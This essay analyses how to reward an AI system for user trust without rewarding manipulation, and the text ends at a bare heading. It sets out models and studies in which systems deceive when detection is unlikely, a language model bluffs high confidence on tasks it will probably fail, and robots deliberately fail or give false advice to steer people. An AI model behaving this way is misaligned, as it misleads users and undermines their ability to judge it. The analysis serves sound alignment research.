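# How to specify an AI system's aims about user trust without rewarding manipulation

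## Trust, trustworthiness and the problem of rewarding trust

A trust objective is any part of an AI system's goal or reward that depends on how much, or how accurately, people trust the system. People make little use of tools they distrust and can be harmed by tools they trust too much, so a designer may want to make users' trust one of the system's aims. But a system can raise trust without deserving it. A chatbot that sounds sure of itself and flatters its users may win more trust than one that admits its mistakes, in which case rewarding trust in effect rewards flattery. Writing a trust objective that avoids this problem requires psychology, philosophy and machine learning, which don't all use "trust" in quite the same sense.

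### What trust is

Research on how people interact with machines relies heavily on a definition from *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of why people use automatic systems too much or too little. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. Both conditions are necessary. Someone who has already checked a calculator's sum by hand is no longer uncertain, so she doesn't need to trust the calculator. Nor does she need to trust a weather forecast on a day when she is staying in, because a wrong forecast wouldn't affect her.

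Calling trust an attitude takes a side in a dispute over its definition. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor them. Other writers define it as an expectation, or as the vulnerable state a person is in after handing something over. Lee and See order these definitions using a scheme from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. In this scheme, trust is an attitude. Defining it as behaviour confuses it with other things that affect behaviour, such as the operator's workload or her confidence in her own skill. An operator who trusts a system but has no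 time to switch it on would be counted as distrusting it.

Many philosophers think it is a mistake to talk of trusting machines. On the accounts that Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI*, calls agent-centred, trusting someone means relying on them and also crediting them with good will or a commitment, so that a failure can count as a betrayal. A machine such as a vacuum cleaner has no good will. Viehoff contrasts these accounts with several newer ones. On the most radical, Nguyen's, trusting something means relying on it without stopping to ask whether it will fail, so a person can trust a rope or the ground. The psychologists Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, accept that the sceptics may be right about the concept but point out that people trust AI systems anyway. They cite a preprint in which participants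 found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

The psychological fact is enough for designing an objective, because the reward would depend on the attitudes people actually have. But if trusting something means no longer checking it, as in Nguyen's account, then rewarding an AI system for being trusted rewards it for having users who no longer check it.

### What trust rests on

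Mayer and colleagues reduce a long list of proposed grounds for trust to ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so a good analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer. Integrity is the trustee's adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. A firm that openly and consistently puts profit above everything else therefore lacks integrity unless the truster accepts that principle. Benevolence is the trustee's wish to do the truster good for reasons other than gain. A trustee can have some of these qualities without the others. In their example, a junior employee looks for a mentor. A manager who knows the company thoroughly and has a spotless record may still feel no attachment to the junior, and may pass on a confession of past mistakes if that serves the firm. A kind manager who doesn't know how the company works could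 ruin the junior's career by telling the wrong people about those mistakes.

Lee and See apply the same grounds to machines under other names. Performance is what the system does and how reliably. Process is how it does it, and whether the method suits the situation. Purpose is why somebody built it. Purpose differs from the other two because a user mostly has to be told about it, whereas she can learn about performance by using the system. She can find out whether a recipe worked by cooking it, but following a hotel recommendation doesn't show her whether it was the best deal or came with a kickback to the company behind the assistant. The security writer Bruce Schneier raises the hotel case in *AI and Trust*. Lee and See also report that trust resting on a single ground tends to be fragile, and that trust based on an understanding of motives holds up better than trust based on reliable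 performance alone.

Trust can also be cognitive or affective. Cognitive trust rests on evidence about what the other party can do, while affective trust rests on an emotional response to them, such as the sense of being in caring hands. A patient may have cognitive trust in a surgeon she finds cold, and affective trust in a family doctor whose diagnoses she has never tested. An AI system that talks can earn or provoke either kind, and neither necessarily tracks the facts very closely. Everett and colleagues describe how people form impressions of competence and moral character quickly, often automatically, from minimal cues, and how irrelevant features such as good looks mislead them. They argue that people extend these habits to AI systems when they treat those systems as social partners.

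### Trust without reliance, and either without trustworthiness

Reliance is acting on what a system says or does, whatever one thinks of the system. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that make a system deserve trust: competence, honesty and serving the user's interests. People confuse trust, reliance and trustworthiness because they usually occur together in daily life, but they can occur separately.

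Reliance, trust and trustworthiness can each occur without the other two. A driver in a small town might have three garages to choose from. She relies on the first because no other opens before work, though she thinks, correctly, that its owner pads his bills. She trusts the charming owner of the second but has never needed to go there. He is careless with brakes and does not deserve her trust. The third opened last month, and its mechanic is skilled and honest, but she has never heard of him, so she neither trusts him nor relies on him.

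People's stated trust in AI can also differ from their behaviour. Everett and colleagues point to a good deal of research in which people say they trust a system and then don't use it, perhaps because new technology makes them anxious or the stakes look high. The reverse, in which people rely on a system they say they don't trust, has been studied less but is more relevant to trust objectives. In a cross-cultural preprint that they discuss, people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but changed their moral judgements about as much after advice from either. An engineer who had only the behavioural data would conclude that the participants trusted both advisers equally. Lack of choice also makes people appear more trusting than they are. Mayer and colleagues observe that an employee can work smoothly with a colleague he distrusts if a powerful manager would punish any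 betrayal, and Schneier expects that people will often have to rely on AI systems because they have no alternative.

Users can also trust a system more or less than its trustworthiness warrants. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. They also describe paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. More trust would have helped in the mills but made things worse on the ship.

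Building a safer and more reliable system doesn't necessarily close this gap because, as Everett and colleagues put it, engineers cannot program trust, which users infer for themselves. In the usual psychological model, actual trustworthiness leads to perceived trustworthiness, then to trust, and then to behaviour, but no step reliably produces the next. For example, explanations of an AI system's outputs may give people better grounds for trust, but the evidence on whether they increase trust is mixed. People can also perceive a system as trustworthy when it isn't. Schneier predicts this of the assistants that large companies will sell: "It will act trustworthy, but it will not be trustworthy." His argument is about commercial incentives and doesn't rest on measurements, though nothing in the psychology rules it out.

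### What a reward for trust pays for

A system's objective is whatever its design or training directs it towards. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and feedback, the designer writes the objective as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each action or outcome. The training procedure adjusts the system to increase its total reward. Anything the designer cared about but left out of the reward function does not affect that adjustment.

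Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they reward a measure that usually goes along with it. Specification gaming occurs when a system scores well on that measure but misses the aim behind it. For example, a program trained to avoid losing a video game may learn to pause the game indefinitely, which avoids a loss without playing well. The harder a system is trained on the measure, the less reliably the measure tracks the aim, because training favours whatever raises the measure most easily.

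An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen with trust. Suppose users rate their trust in an assistant from 1 to 10 after each session. Better accuracy would raise the average rating by half a point, because users check few of the answers, while a warmer and more confident manner would raise it by a point and a half. Suppose also that the two changes are equally easy to learn but compete with each other, because confident answers leave out the doubts that an accurate answer would include. Training on the ratings would then favour the warmer, more confident manner, even though the designer had reasonably chosen a measure that rises with accuracy.

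An objective that rewards user trust can fail in two ways, which need different remedies. First, the measure can diverge from actual trust. A system that bribes people to tick the top box on a survey raises its score without changing their attitudes, and a better measure would expose this. Second, trust can diverge from trustworthiness. A system that persuades people to trust it far more than it deserves has really raised their trust, so it would be rewarded even under a perfect measure. To prevent this, the designer has to change what the objective targets or forbid some ways of achieving it.

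Here, deception means intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief. Manipulation means influence that works by tricking, pressuring or bypassing a person's judgement instead of informing it, though philosophers dispute exactly what makes influence manipulative.

### The trust-maximizer

In February 2022, Jan Kirchner and Karl von Wendt posted the most direct trust objective on record to the forum LessWrong, as part of the AI Safety Camp research programme. They asked what would happen if an artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most of what human minds can do, had the goal to "maximize the total expected trust in it by human adults", with trust totalled over time as well as over people. They called such a system a trust-maximizer and suggested that, under some conditions, honesty might be its best long-run strategy.

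The authors did not claim to have a safe design, and they said they were not trying to solve the problem of defining and measuring trust. When a reader objected that the definition was the interesting part of the work, they replied that they had left out the hard part because they had no solution to it. Another reader proposed replacing trust with something harder to game, such as a record of correct predictions. The authors declined because a light switch would be trustworthy by that standard, and they meant the ordinary human notion of trust, including its emotional side, such as a child's trust in her mother. This fairly describes what people mean by trust, but it keeps affective trust, the kind least constrained by evidence, in the objective.

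The proposal rewards the amount of trust users place in a system, so it would have rewarded a navigation system like the one on the *Royal Majesty* for the crew's trust even while the system was malfunctioning. A designer could instead target trust that matches the system's reliability, or leave trust out and reward only the properties that make a system trustworthy.

Another question is whose trust should count. The paper aims to count only the trust of clear-minded adults who can make rational, informed decisions and are free of drugs and psychological pressure. That excludes the obvious abuses, but it gives no test for people who are exhausted, newly bereaved, or in the early stages of dementia and lucid most mornings, who also use AI systems.

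The last difficulty is in the same passage, where the authors said that it would count as deception if the system itself drugged or pressured people into trusting it, so an honest strategy would exclude this. But an assistant could tell a lonely man only true things about his isolation, choosing the time and wording so that he comes to depend on it, and it isn't clear what false belief it would have caused. If it caused none, a rule against deception doesn't cover the case, and his trust still adds to the total.

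## Maximizing trust over time: when honesty pays and when deception pays

Kirchner and von Wendt argue for the trust-maximizer on the grounds that trust is slow to gain and quick to lose. They compare it to a tree, which takes a long time to grow and minutes to cut down. A lie may win trust faster than the truth would, but a single exposure can destroy all of it, and the longer a deception runs, the more chances people have to see through it. An honest system has no lies to expose, so a system that aims for as much trust as possible for as long as possible should be honest.

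People lie to gain trust all the time and often benefit from it, but according to the paper, they want trust for the sake of something else. A politician needs it until the election, or at most until the end of a term, and a swindler needs it until the money has changed hands. Being exposed after that does them little harm, because they already have what they wanted. A system whose final goal is trust never reaches such a point, because every later period in which people distrust it lowers the total trust it receives over time.

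The authors add that deception is harder to keep up for a liar who depends on many partners, human or artificial, while an honest system can get help more easily. An honest trust-maximizer would also have reason to support education, law enforcement and the fight against disinformation. These would raise general trust and make lies easier to catch, including any of its own.

The authors grant that honesty may build trust more slowly, that this trust may level off below what a liar can temporarily reach, and that rivals can ruin an honest reputation with false accusations. Which strategy wins depends on the total trust each produces over time, which the authors don't calculate.

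### The price of a lie

A simple model shows when honesty or deception produces more trust over time. The model comes from no published source, and its numbers are only illustrative. Suppose trust ranges from 0 to 1 and time is divided into periods, such as days or years. An honest system gets trust h in every period. A deceptive system gets d, which is higher than h, until people uncover the deception, which happens with probability q in each period. From then on it gets r, which is lower than h. The discount factor g, between 0 and 1, is how much trust in the next period counts relative to the same trust now.

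Honesty is worth h + gh + g²h + …, which comes to h/(1 − g). Call the value of deception D. The system collects d at once. With probability 1 − q nobody finds out, and in the next period the system is back where it started, with D ahead of it. With probability q it gets r for ever, which is worth r/(1 − g). So

D = d + g[(1 − q)D + qr/(1 − g)],

and solving for D gives

D = [d + gqr/(1 − g)] / (1 − g + gq).

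Honesty wins if h/(1 − g) is greater than D. Multiplying out and cancelling turns that condition into

gq(h − r)/(1 − g) > d − h.

The right side is what the system gains from one period of lying. The left side is what it can expect to lose: the chance of exposure times the drop from h to r in every later period, discounted. Solving for q gives the threshold:

q > (1 − g)(d − h) / (g(h − r)).

With h = 0.7, d = 0.9, r = 0.1 and g = 0.95, the threshold is about 1.8% per period. Honesty then yields more trust over time if people would uncover the deception within 57 periods on average, which seems a modest requirement. People would have to watch a system much more closely if it gave less weight to future trust. With g = 0.5 the threshold is 33%, and with g below 0.25 deception yields more trust even if people are certain to uncover it after one period.

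The threshold also depends on how people treat a liar they have caught. If they largely forgive it, so that r is 0.6 and g is again 0.95, the threshold rises to 10.5%. False accusations against honest systems also make lying more advantageous. If an honest system has a 1% chance in each period of falling to 0.1 because of a rival's smear, the original threshold rises from 1.8% to 3.1%.

When q is zero, D is d/(1 − g), which is greater than h/(1 − g) whenever d is greater than h. A system that nobody can catch lying then does better by deceiving than by being honest, however patient it is, so the argument for honesty works only while people can still catch the system lying.

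### How far ahead the system looks

Safety researchers have discussed making AI systems short-sighted to limit deception, since a system that ignores the future has no reason to plan a long-term scheme. Kirchner and von Wendt point out that short-sightedness could instead make a trust-maximizer more deceptive. The model supports their point, because a system that gives less weight to the future has less reason to avoid exposure.

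A system that gives the far future nearly full weight can go wrong even without lying. The paper gives the example of a system that imprisons everybody until it has found a way to settle other planets, in order to prevent self-destructive wars. The prisoners wouldn't trust it, but later generations might be grateful, and if there were enough of them, their trust would outweigh the prisoners' distrust. The paper suggests discounting future trust for this reason but doesn't propose a value.

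The same number, g, affects both the exposure threshold and whether the system will give up trust now for more trust later. Suppose the system can give up all trust for fifty periods and then have the trust of a larger population, at the same level per person. A system that maximizes trust over time will make this trade if the later population is more than 1/g⁵⁰ times as large. The table lists that factor alongside the exposure threshold, using the values of h, d and r from the first example.

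| Discount factor g | Honesty wins if the chance of exposure per period is above | Fifty periods without trust pay if the population grows by a factor of more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | about 10¹⁵ |
| 0.9 | 3.7% | 194 |
| 0.95 | 1.8% | 13 |
| 0.99 | 0.34% | 1.7 |
| 0.999 | 0.03% | 1.05 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, even a slight risk of exposure keeps the system honest, but it would accept fifty periods of universal distrust in exchange for a population less than twice as large. At 0.9, no likely population growth would make that trade worthwhile, but people have to be ten times better at catching lies to keep the system honest. The authors called this a difficult balance in the comments. A designer might do better to forbid imprisonment outright and choose the discount factor solely to encourage honesty.

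How far ahead the system looks also depends on what "it" means in "trust in it". An artificial general intelligence could be a loose network of systems with separate rewards, or could copy itself, according to the paper. If "it" instead means one particular model, which its developer will eventually replace, trust after the replacement doesn't count, so the model is in much the same position as the politician. A 10% chance of replacement in each period lowers the effective discount factor from 0.95 to 0.855 and raises the exposure threshold from 1.8% to 5.7%.

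The authors suggest attaching the trust to a brand, such as Google, which outlives any one product. The system would then have a strong reason to control where the name appears. But they also saw that a brand can go on anything. The system could buy products that people already trust and put its own label on them, which would raise its total trust even though it had done nothing to earn it.

### Objections from the comments

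One commenter described a plan in which the system gains trust quickly by any means available, then kills everyone before they can discover its lies and change their minds. If trust works like a review score, it would stay at its peak. The reply was that total trust is the area under the curve of trust over time. Dead people add nothing to that area, so the system would have reason to keep humanity alive and even to increase the population.

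That answers the objection for a sum but not for an average. As the commenter pointed out, if the measure is the share of people who follow the system's recommendations, it becomes zero divided by zero when nobody is left, and the result depends on how the programmer handled that case. An average also rises whenever someone with below-average trust drops out. The problem with a sum is that two billion people with trust of 0.5 count for more than one billion with trust of 0.9.

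The same commenter worried that a system still in training could get stuck on such a plan even if honesty would do better in the end, just as a game-playing program may end up just pausing the game. The authors agreed that this could happen. The problem extends beyond the killing scenario, because their argument compares finished strategies, while a system in training has to discover them. A flattering lie can bring a benefit within one conversation, but the advantage of honesty may take thousands to appear.

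Another commenter doubted that being caught hurts a liar much, since a political leader's followers usually carry on as before. In the model this means that r is close to h. Von Wendt replied by distinguishing trust in what a leader says from trust that he is good for one's own side. He suggested that even Putin's most loyal followers realize Putin often lies, but accept it because they think they win when he wins, and would feel betrayed only if he acted against their interests.

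This is a plausible account of political loyalty, but it counts further against the proposal. If the objective includes the second kind of trust, a system can take sides to protect itself from losing trust when its deception is exposed. Maximizing the sum of trust doesn't require reconciling hostile groups, because trust of 0.95 from half the population and 0.2 from the other half adds up to more than 0.5 from everyone. Von Wendt thought a trust-maximizer would have to reconcile them because it would seek everybody's trust.

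A third commenter said that the system would switch to deception as soon as it could reliably game the designers' measure of trust. The authors conceded that any reward function can be gamed, but argued that trust has an advantage because gaming it would undermine "justified" long-term trust. This argument assumes that the reward already tracks justified trust, which they had left open. If the system controls the measure, its score stays at d even after people have found it out. In the model, r then equals d, and honesty scores lower than deception at every value of q.

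### The late switch and the economics of reputation

The authors also worried that a system might become so good at lying that people could no more see through it than a dog can see through its master's tricks. They thought it would probably have to be honest for some time before it got that far, and they found it unclear what would then motivate it to switch to deception. In the model, the system has a motive to switch once q, the chance of exposure, falls below the threshold, because deception is then the better strategy.

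The prospect of such a fall also affects what the system does beforehand. Suppose it expects that nobody will be able to catch it from the next period on. If it were exposed now, it would lose a future at d rather than a future at h, so it stays honest at any risk of exposure above 1.3% instead of 1.8%. A system that expects a chance to deceive undetected therefore behaves slightly better beforehand than one that never expects such a chance, and a good record is weak evidence of how it will behave later.

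*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives she doesn't know and whose reliability she can judge only by what he does. He becomes credible by repeatedly giving her accurate and valuable information. An enemy therefore gains by acting like a friend until he can gain more by using his reputation to deceive her. The small model above gives the same result if the system knows its end date. With no discounting and a 5% chance of exposure in each period when it lies, a system that will run for a hundred periods is honest for the first 94 and lies in the last six, with nearly a three-in-four chance of never being caught.

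Users who knew the end date and the system's motives would expect this. They would distrust the system in the last periods, so it would have no reputation worth protecting just before them. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so nobody would ever trust it. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a little doubt about what the other player wants is enough to make a reputation worth having, which can prevent this unravelling. As long as users think the system might be honest by nature, a dishonest one gains by appearing honest. This supports both Kirchner and von Wendt's argument for most of the system's life and the late switch at the end.

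In his lecture notes, Cabral (2005) separates models in which trust depends on repeated dealings from models in which a reputation is a belief about what someone is like. In the first kind, people respond to exposed deception by withdrawing trust as a punishment, which they can end when it has served its purpose. In the second kind, they learn from the exposure that they are dealing with a liar, and they have less reason to change their minds. The model's permanent drop to r fits the second kind better.

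Honesty doesn't always earn trust, even for a patient firm. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) models a firm that tells each of a series of customers what quality it intends to deliver. Later customers can see whether it kept its word. Some firms always do, while others do so only when it's profitable. If customers think a firm sometimes has no choice about quality, like a contractor who may fall ill, a patient firm of either kind can secure nearly the payoff it would get if every customer believed it. Without that uncertainty, there is an equilibrium (a set of strategies that no player can improve on alone) in which customers take any promise of high quality as a sign that the firm will cheat. Even an honest firm then promises low quality, delivers it, and sells nothing. A truthful AI system could be stuck with a low h for a similar reason.

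Of these models, *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) comes closest to a trust objective. An AI agent reports high or low confidence that it can do a task, and the user either pays it a fee to try or does the task herself. The agent keeps the fee whether it succeeds or fails, so strictly speaking it is rewarded for reliance rather than trust. The user doesn't know how honest or able the agent is, and she learns how it performs only when she gives it the task. The paper solves the game for two periods, with the second standing in for everything that comes later. Honest reporting is never an equilibrium. If the user took every report as honest, she would blame a failure on bad luck, so the agent could claim high confidence on a hard task without hurting its reputation.

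Suppose a user hands over a task only when the agent reports high confidence. Patience then does less to keep the agent honest than it does in the simple model. If one failure could cost the agent her trust, a short-sighted agent bluffs on every hard task and a patient one bluffs on some of them. The patient agent bluffs more often as her trust grows, because she is more willing to excuse a failure. Once her trust is strong enough to survive a failure, the agent bluffs on every hard task, however patient it is. The simple model treats q, the chance of exposure, as fixed. If exposure becomes less likely as trust grows, an agent that succeeds in maximizing trust weakens its own reason to be honest.

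Arghal and colleagues then replaced the agent with a language model and told the model its true chance of success, so that it couldn't overstate its confidence by mistake. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and low confidence on fewer than 2% of the easy ones. In a second test, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and had to judge its own accuracy. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points outside the game and by 19 points under the game's incentives. When it reported at least 90% confidence, it was correct 87% of the time outside the game and 74% of the time in it.

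The user in these experiments was a mathematical rule, and the researchers described the incentives to the model instead of training it on them. We therefore can't infer from the results how often a system trained for trust would bluff, but they suggest that a language model can work out that bluffing is to its advantage. In states where the best strategy in theory was to bluff on every hard task, the model bluffed on only 72%, because it underestimated how readily the user would hand over the task.

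### How often people notice

Deception hurts a system only if someone notices that a statement is false, concludes that the system is dishonest and not just mistaken, and trusts it less as a result. Recent experiments mostly measure whether people notice false statements.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning problems that tempt people towards a wrong first answer. Some could consult a chatbot secretly prompted to be right on some problems and confidently wrong on others. Their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made participants more confident, even after errors. Participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to Orland's Ars Technica article, *"Cognitive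 surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking*.

The 19.7% figure is far above the 1.8% threshold in the first example, but overruling a wrong answer isn't the same as deciding that the chatbot lied. If a system tells one lie per period and fewer than about one in eleven of the people who overrule it also lose their trust in it, then q is below the threshold and deception produces more trust over time than honesty. The experiment doesn't show how many would. Its participants could also have worked out the answers for themselves, whereas a system that wanted to avoid exposure would lie about things its users can't check, such as whether a hotel recommendation came with a kickback. But if a system tells the same lie to a million people, only one of them has to prove it in public, so q may be fairly high for lies told to everyone and very low for lies tailored to one person.

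People catch more errors when they have a reason to look for them. In the third of Shaw and Nave's experiments, participants earned money for correct answers and learned immediately whether each answer was right. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an account from the researchers' own university, reports that participants were far more likely to override wrong advice under these conditions. The faulty chatbot still lowered their accuracy, though, and outside a laboratory feedback often comes late or never. Shaw and Nave also found that people with more trust in AI followed wrong answers more often. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with Arghal and colleagues' finding that trusting users are easier to bluff.

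Surveys can't measure how many false statements people miss, because people can report only the ones they notice. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had come across hallucinations (false statements that a language model presents as fact), 18% said they hadn't, and 14% were unsure. One participant wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". Of those who had come across them, 58% named poor content quality as the main sign. That sign will probably become less common as models write better. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people trust an answer more when it includes phrases such as "I am sure", and that they trust longer answers more even when those answers are less accurate. A developer who only wanted clearer and more confident prose could therefore lower q unintentionally.

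## What robots do when trust enters their reward

Kirchner and von Wendt could only argue about how a trust-maximizer would behave, but roboticists had already computed its behavior in a small case. Their research concerns robots that estimate how much a person trusts them and use that estimate to plan. The estimate is useful because people who distrust a robot take over its work or ignore its advice. In much of this research, the robot's reward comes from a task, and trust is only a means of doing the task well. Some researchers have also included trust in the reward.

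### A robot that infers trust

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people work with a robot arm to clear three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or picks up the object instead. The team gains 1 point if the robot clears a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. The team loses nothing if the robot drops a bottle, but loses 4 points if it drops the can and 9 if it breaks the glass. If the person steps in, the score doesn't change.

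The robot can't observe trust, so its planner, a partially observable Markov decision process, treats trust as a hidden quantity with seven levels and keeps a probability for each. The planner updates these probabilities by comparing what the person does with what people at each level would be likely to do. Chen and colleagues learned those tendencies from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online, chose when to step in, and rated their trust after every move. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed, with the largest drops when trust had been high.

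Some moves reveal much more about trust than others. In the model, a person estimates the robot's chance of success, works out the expected reward x of letting it try, and lets it try with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Suppose one person gives the robot a 50% chance with any object and another gives it 90%. The first would let it take a bottle 62% of the time but the glass only 5% of the time. The second would allow the bottle 71% of the time and the glass 86%. If the planner initially assigns a 50% probability to each person, permission to take a bottle raises the probability of the second person to just 53%, while permission to take the glass raises it to 95%.

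The researchers tested the planner with 201 people online and 20 in person. Half worked with it, and half worked with a planner that ignored trust and started with the most valuable object, the glass. The trust-aware planner started with the bottles, where even a distrustful person has little reason to interfere, and left the glass until last. Online, people working with it stepped in 31% less often for the glass and 54% less often for the can. In person, the reductions were 71% and 100%, though each group had only ten people. The robot never failed in these experiments, so people who came to trust it more were also better informed about it.

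### Failing on purpose and failing out of sight

Chen and colleagues then used the model they had learned from people to simulate a robot that dropped the glass nine times out of ten. Letting such a robot take the glass loses the team 7.8 points on average, so the team does better if the person steps in. A planner that maximized the team's reward now took the glass first, because people trust the robot least at the start and are most likely to stop it then.

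Next they allowed the robot to fail on purpose and cut the reward for clearing a bottle to 0.3, so a deliberate drop lost little reward. The reward-maximizing planner now began with the can, because the person's response to it reveals a good deal about her trust and dropping it carries a smaller penalty than dropping the glass. If she let the robot go ahead, the planner inferred that her trust was high. It then had the robot fail at the bottles deliberately, so that she would probably stop it when it reached for the glass. If she stepped in at the can, her trust was already low, so the planner skipped the deliberate failures.

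For comparison, another planner maximized trust instead of the team's reward. It went for the glass first. People were most likely to step in then, and if they did, they wouldn't see the robot fail. If they didn't, an early failure would reduce trust less than a late one, because there was less trust to lose. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the reward-maximizer averaged −1.36 points and the trust-maximizer −1.65. The difference is statistically significant but small, about a thirtieth of the penalty for a broken glass.

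An observer can learn little about a robot's aim from its opening move. The trust-maximizer starts with the glass to keep people from seeing its worst weakness. Before deliberate failure was an option, the reward-maximizer also started with the glass, but to prevent a breakage. The trust-maximizer orders the work so that people are less likely to collect evidence that would lower their trust, without ever giving anyone false evidence.

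The reward-maximizing robot is the one that deceives people. A person who watches it drop bottles on purpose comes to believe, falsely, that it can't hold a bottle. Her lower trust is then appropriate for the glass but not for the bottles. The planner can't separate the two because the model represents trust in the whole robot as a single number, a simplification that Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They also assumed that people wouldn't expect the robot to deceive them, and they didn't test the deliberate failures on real people, who might have become suspicious. The arm couldn't speak, but one that could might have warned her about the glass instead.

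### Exploiting a trusting person

In the table-clearing task, the robot and the person share a reward. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) drops that assumption. In its model, a trusting person doesn't know the robot's objective and learns it from the robot's actions, assuming the robot isn't trying to influence her. In Lee and See's terms, she trusts the robot's purpose, whereas people in the table-clearing task had to trust their robot's performance.

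In one example, a robot and a person lay a table in two rounds. Only one of them can carry plates in each round, up to two at a time. At the end, each earns a point for every plate on the table, minus a cost for the plates they carried. The cost for each round is the square of the number of plates carried, times 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person. If she knew how low the robot's cost was, the robot would carry two plates in each round, earning 2.4 points to her 4. A robot that models her as trusting carries one plate in the first round and then stops. Carrying one plate instead of two makes sense only if the robot's cost factor is above a third, so she concludes that carrying is hard for it and brings two plates herself. The table ends up with three plates instead of four. The robot's reward rises to 2.8, and hers falls by half to 2.

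Suspicion protects her only some of the time. If she allows for the possibility that the robot is misleading her and has good reason to think its costs are low, the trick fails and the robot carries all four plates. If she is suspicious but starts with no idea of its costs, the trick still works.

Losey and Sadigh also tested the idea on ten people, who balanced a simulated pendulum with a robot's help. Part of the robot's reward came from getting the person to do more of the balancing, so in one condition it began each trial by tipping the pendulum. Participants then did more of the work, but the pendulum spent less time upright. On a 7-point scale, their agreement that the robot was trying to keep the pendulum upright fell from 5.60 to 3.45, though keeping it upright was still part of the robot's reward. Their ratings of how well they understood the robot hardly changed, so the robot had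 misled them without making them feel confused.

The paper suggests using this in rehabilitation, where patients can rely too much on a robot's assistance. In a simulation of a person and a robot pushing a table, misleading the person lowered both her costs and the robot's. A user can therefore gain from this kind of influence, but she can also lose, as the plate example shows. The robot's plan doesn't consider whether she gains or loses unless its reward includes her welfare.

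### Adding a bonus for trust

A robot can exploit distrust too. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a person and a robot searching 15 sites for threats. At each site, the robot scans first and recommends whether the person should put on heavy protective gear. Wearing the gear takes time, and going without it risks injury. The mission reward subtracts for lost time and injury, so it is always negative.

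Their model of trust uses two tallies, α for good experiences with the robot and β for bad ones. Trust follows a Beta distribution, a standard way of describing an uncertain proportion, with mean α/(α + β). A correct recommendation adds 10 to α. A wrong one adds 20 to β, because failures affect trust more than successes do. If both tallies are at 50, mean trust is 0.5, and a correct recommendation raises it to 0.55 while a wrong one lowers it to 0.42. The probability that the person follows the recommendation equals her mean trust.

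The robot's behaviour depended on what it expected the person to do when she didn't follow its recommendation. If it expected her to fall back on her own judgement, low trust was of no use to it, and it made honest recommendations. If it expected her to do the opposite of what it recommended, it made false recommendations whenever trust was low. At a trust of 0.2, she would do the opposite 80% of the time, so bad advice would lead to the right action 80% of the time. The bad advice would also lower her trust further, making her easier to steer. In this model, a person who never believes the robot is as useful to it as one who always does. Because failures count double, the robot could lose her trust faster than win it when trust was near the midpoint.

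To correct this, Guo and colleagues added a trust-seeking term to the mission reward R(k) at site k:

R′(k) = R(k) + λ(k)·A(k).

Here A(k) is 1 if the robot's action increases trust and 0 if it doesn't. The weight λ(k) shrinks from about 30 at the first site to 0.04 at the last, so that the robot seeks trust early and concentrates on the mission later. The table gives averages over 10,000 runs. In each run, trust started low (0.33) and the robot's sensor was no better than the advance intelligence the person already had.

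| What the robot expected of a distrustful person | What she actually did | Final trust, without and with the bonus | Mission reward, without and with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opposite of its advice | The opposite | 0.24, 0.35 | −791, −842 |
| The opposite of its advice | Used her own judgement | 0.24, 0.35 | −803, −762 |
| Her own judgement | Used her own judgement | 0.45, 0.45 | −727, −730 |

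The bonus raised trust but reduced the mission reward by about 6% when the robot correctly expected contrary behaviour. When that expectation was wrong, the robot's manipulation backfired, and the bonus improved the mission as well as trust. Correcting the robot's model of people helped even more, raising final trust to 0.45 without any bonus. Where trust started high, the bonus barely reduced the mission reward. The bonus failed at the last site, where a robot facing a distrustful person still gave false advice because there were no later sites where it could benefit from her trust.

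In the simulations, A(k) was 1 whenever the recommendation proved right. This is consistent with the Beta model, where trust rises in exactly those cases, but it means that the bonus rewarded accuracy and made no reference to a person's attitude. That may be why it worked so well against manipulation, since the robot could earn the bonus only by giving correct advice.

Even the recommendation most likely to prove right may not be the one that serves the person best. With the simulation's costs, the gear is worth wearing once the chance of a threat passes 47%, close to the 50% above which recommending it is more likely to prove right than wrong. If injuries cost ten times as much, the gear would be worth wearing above about 4%, but the bonus would still favour recommending it only above 50%.

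### Limiting what the bonus costs

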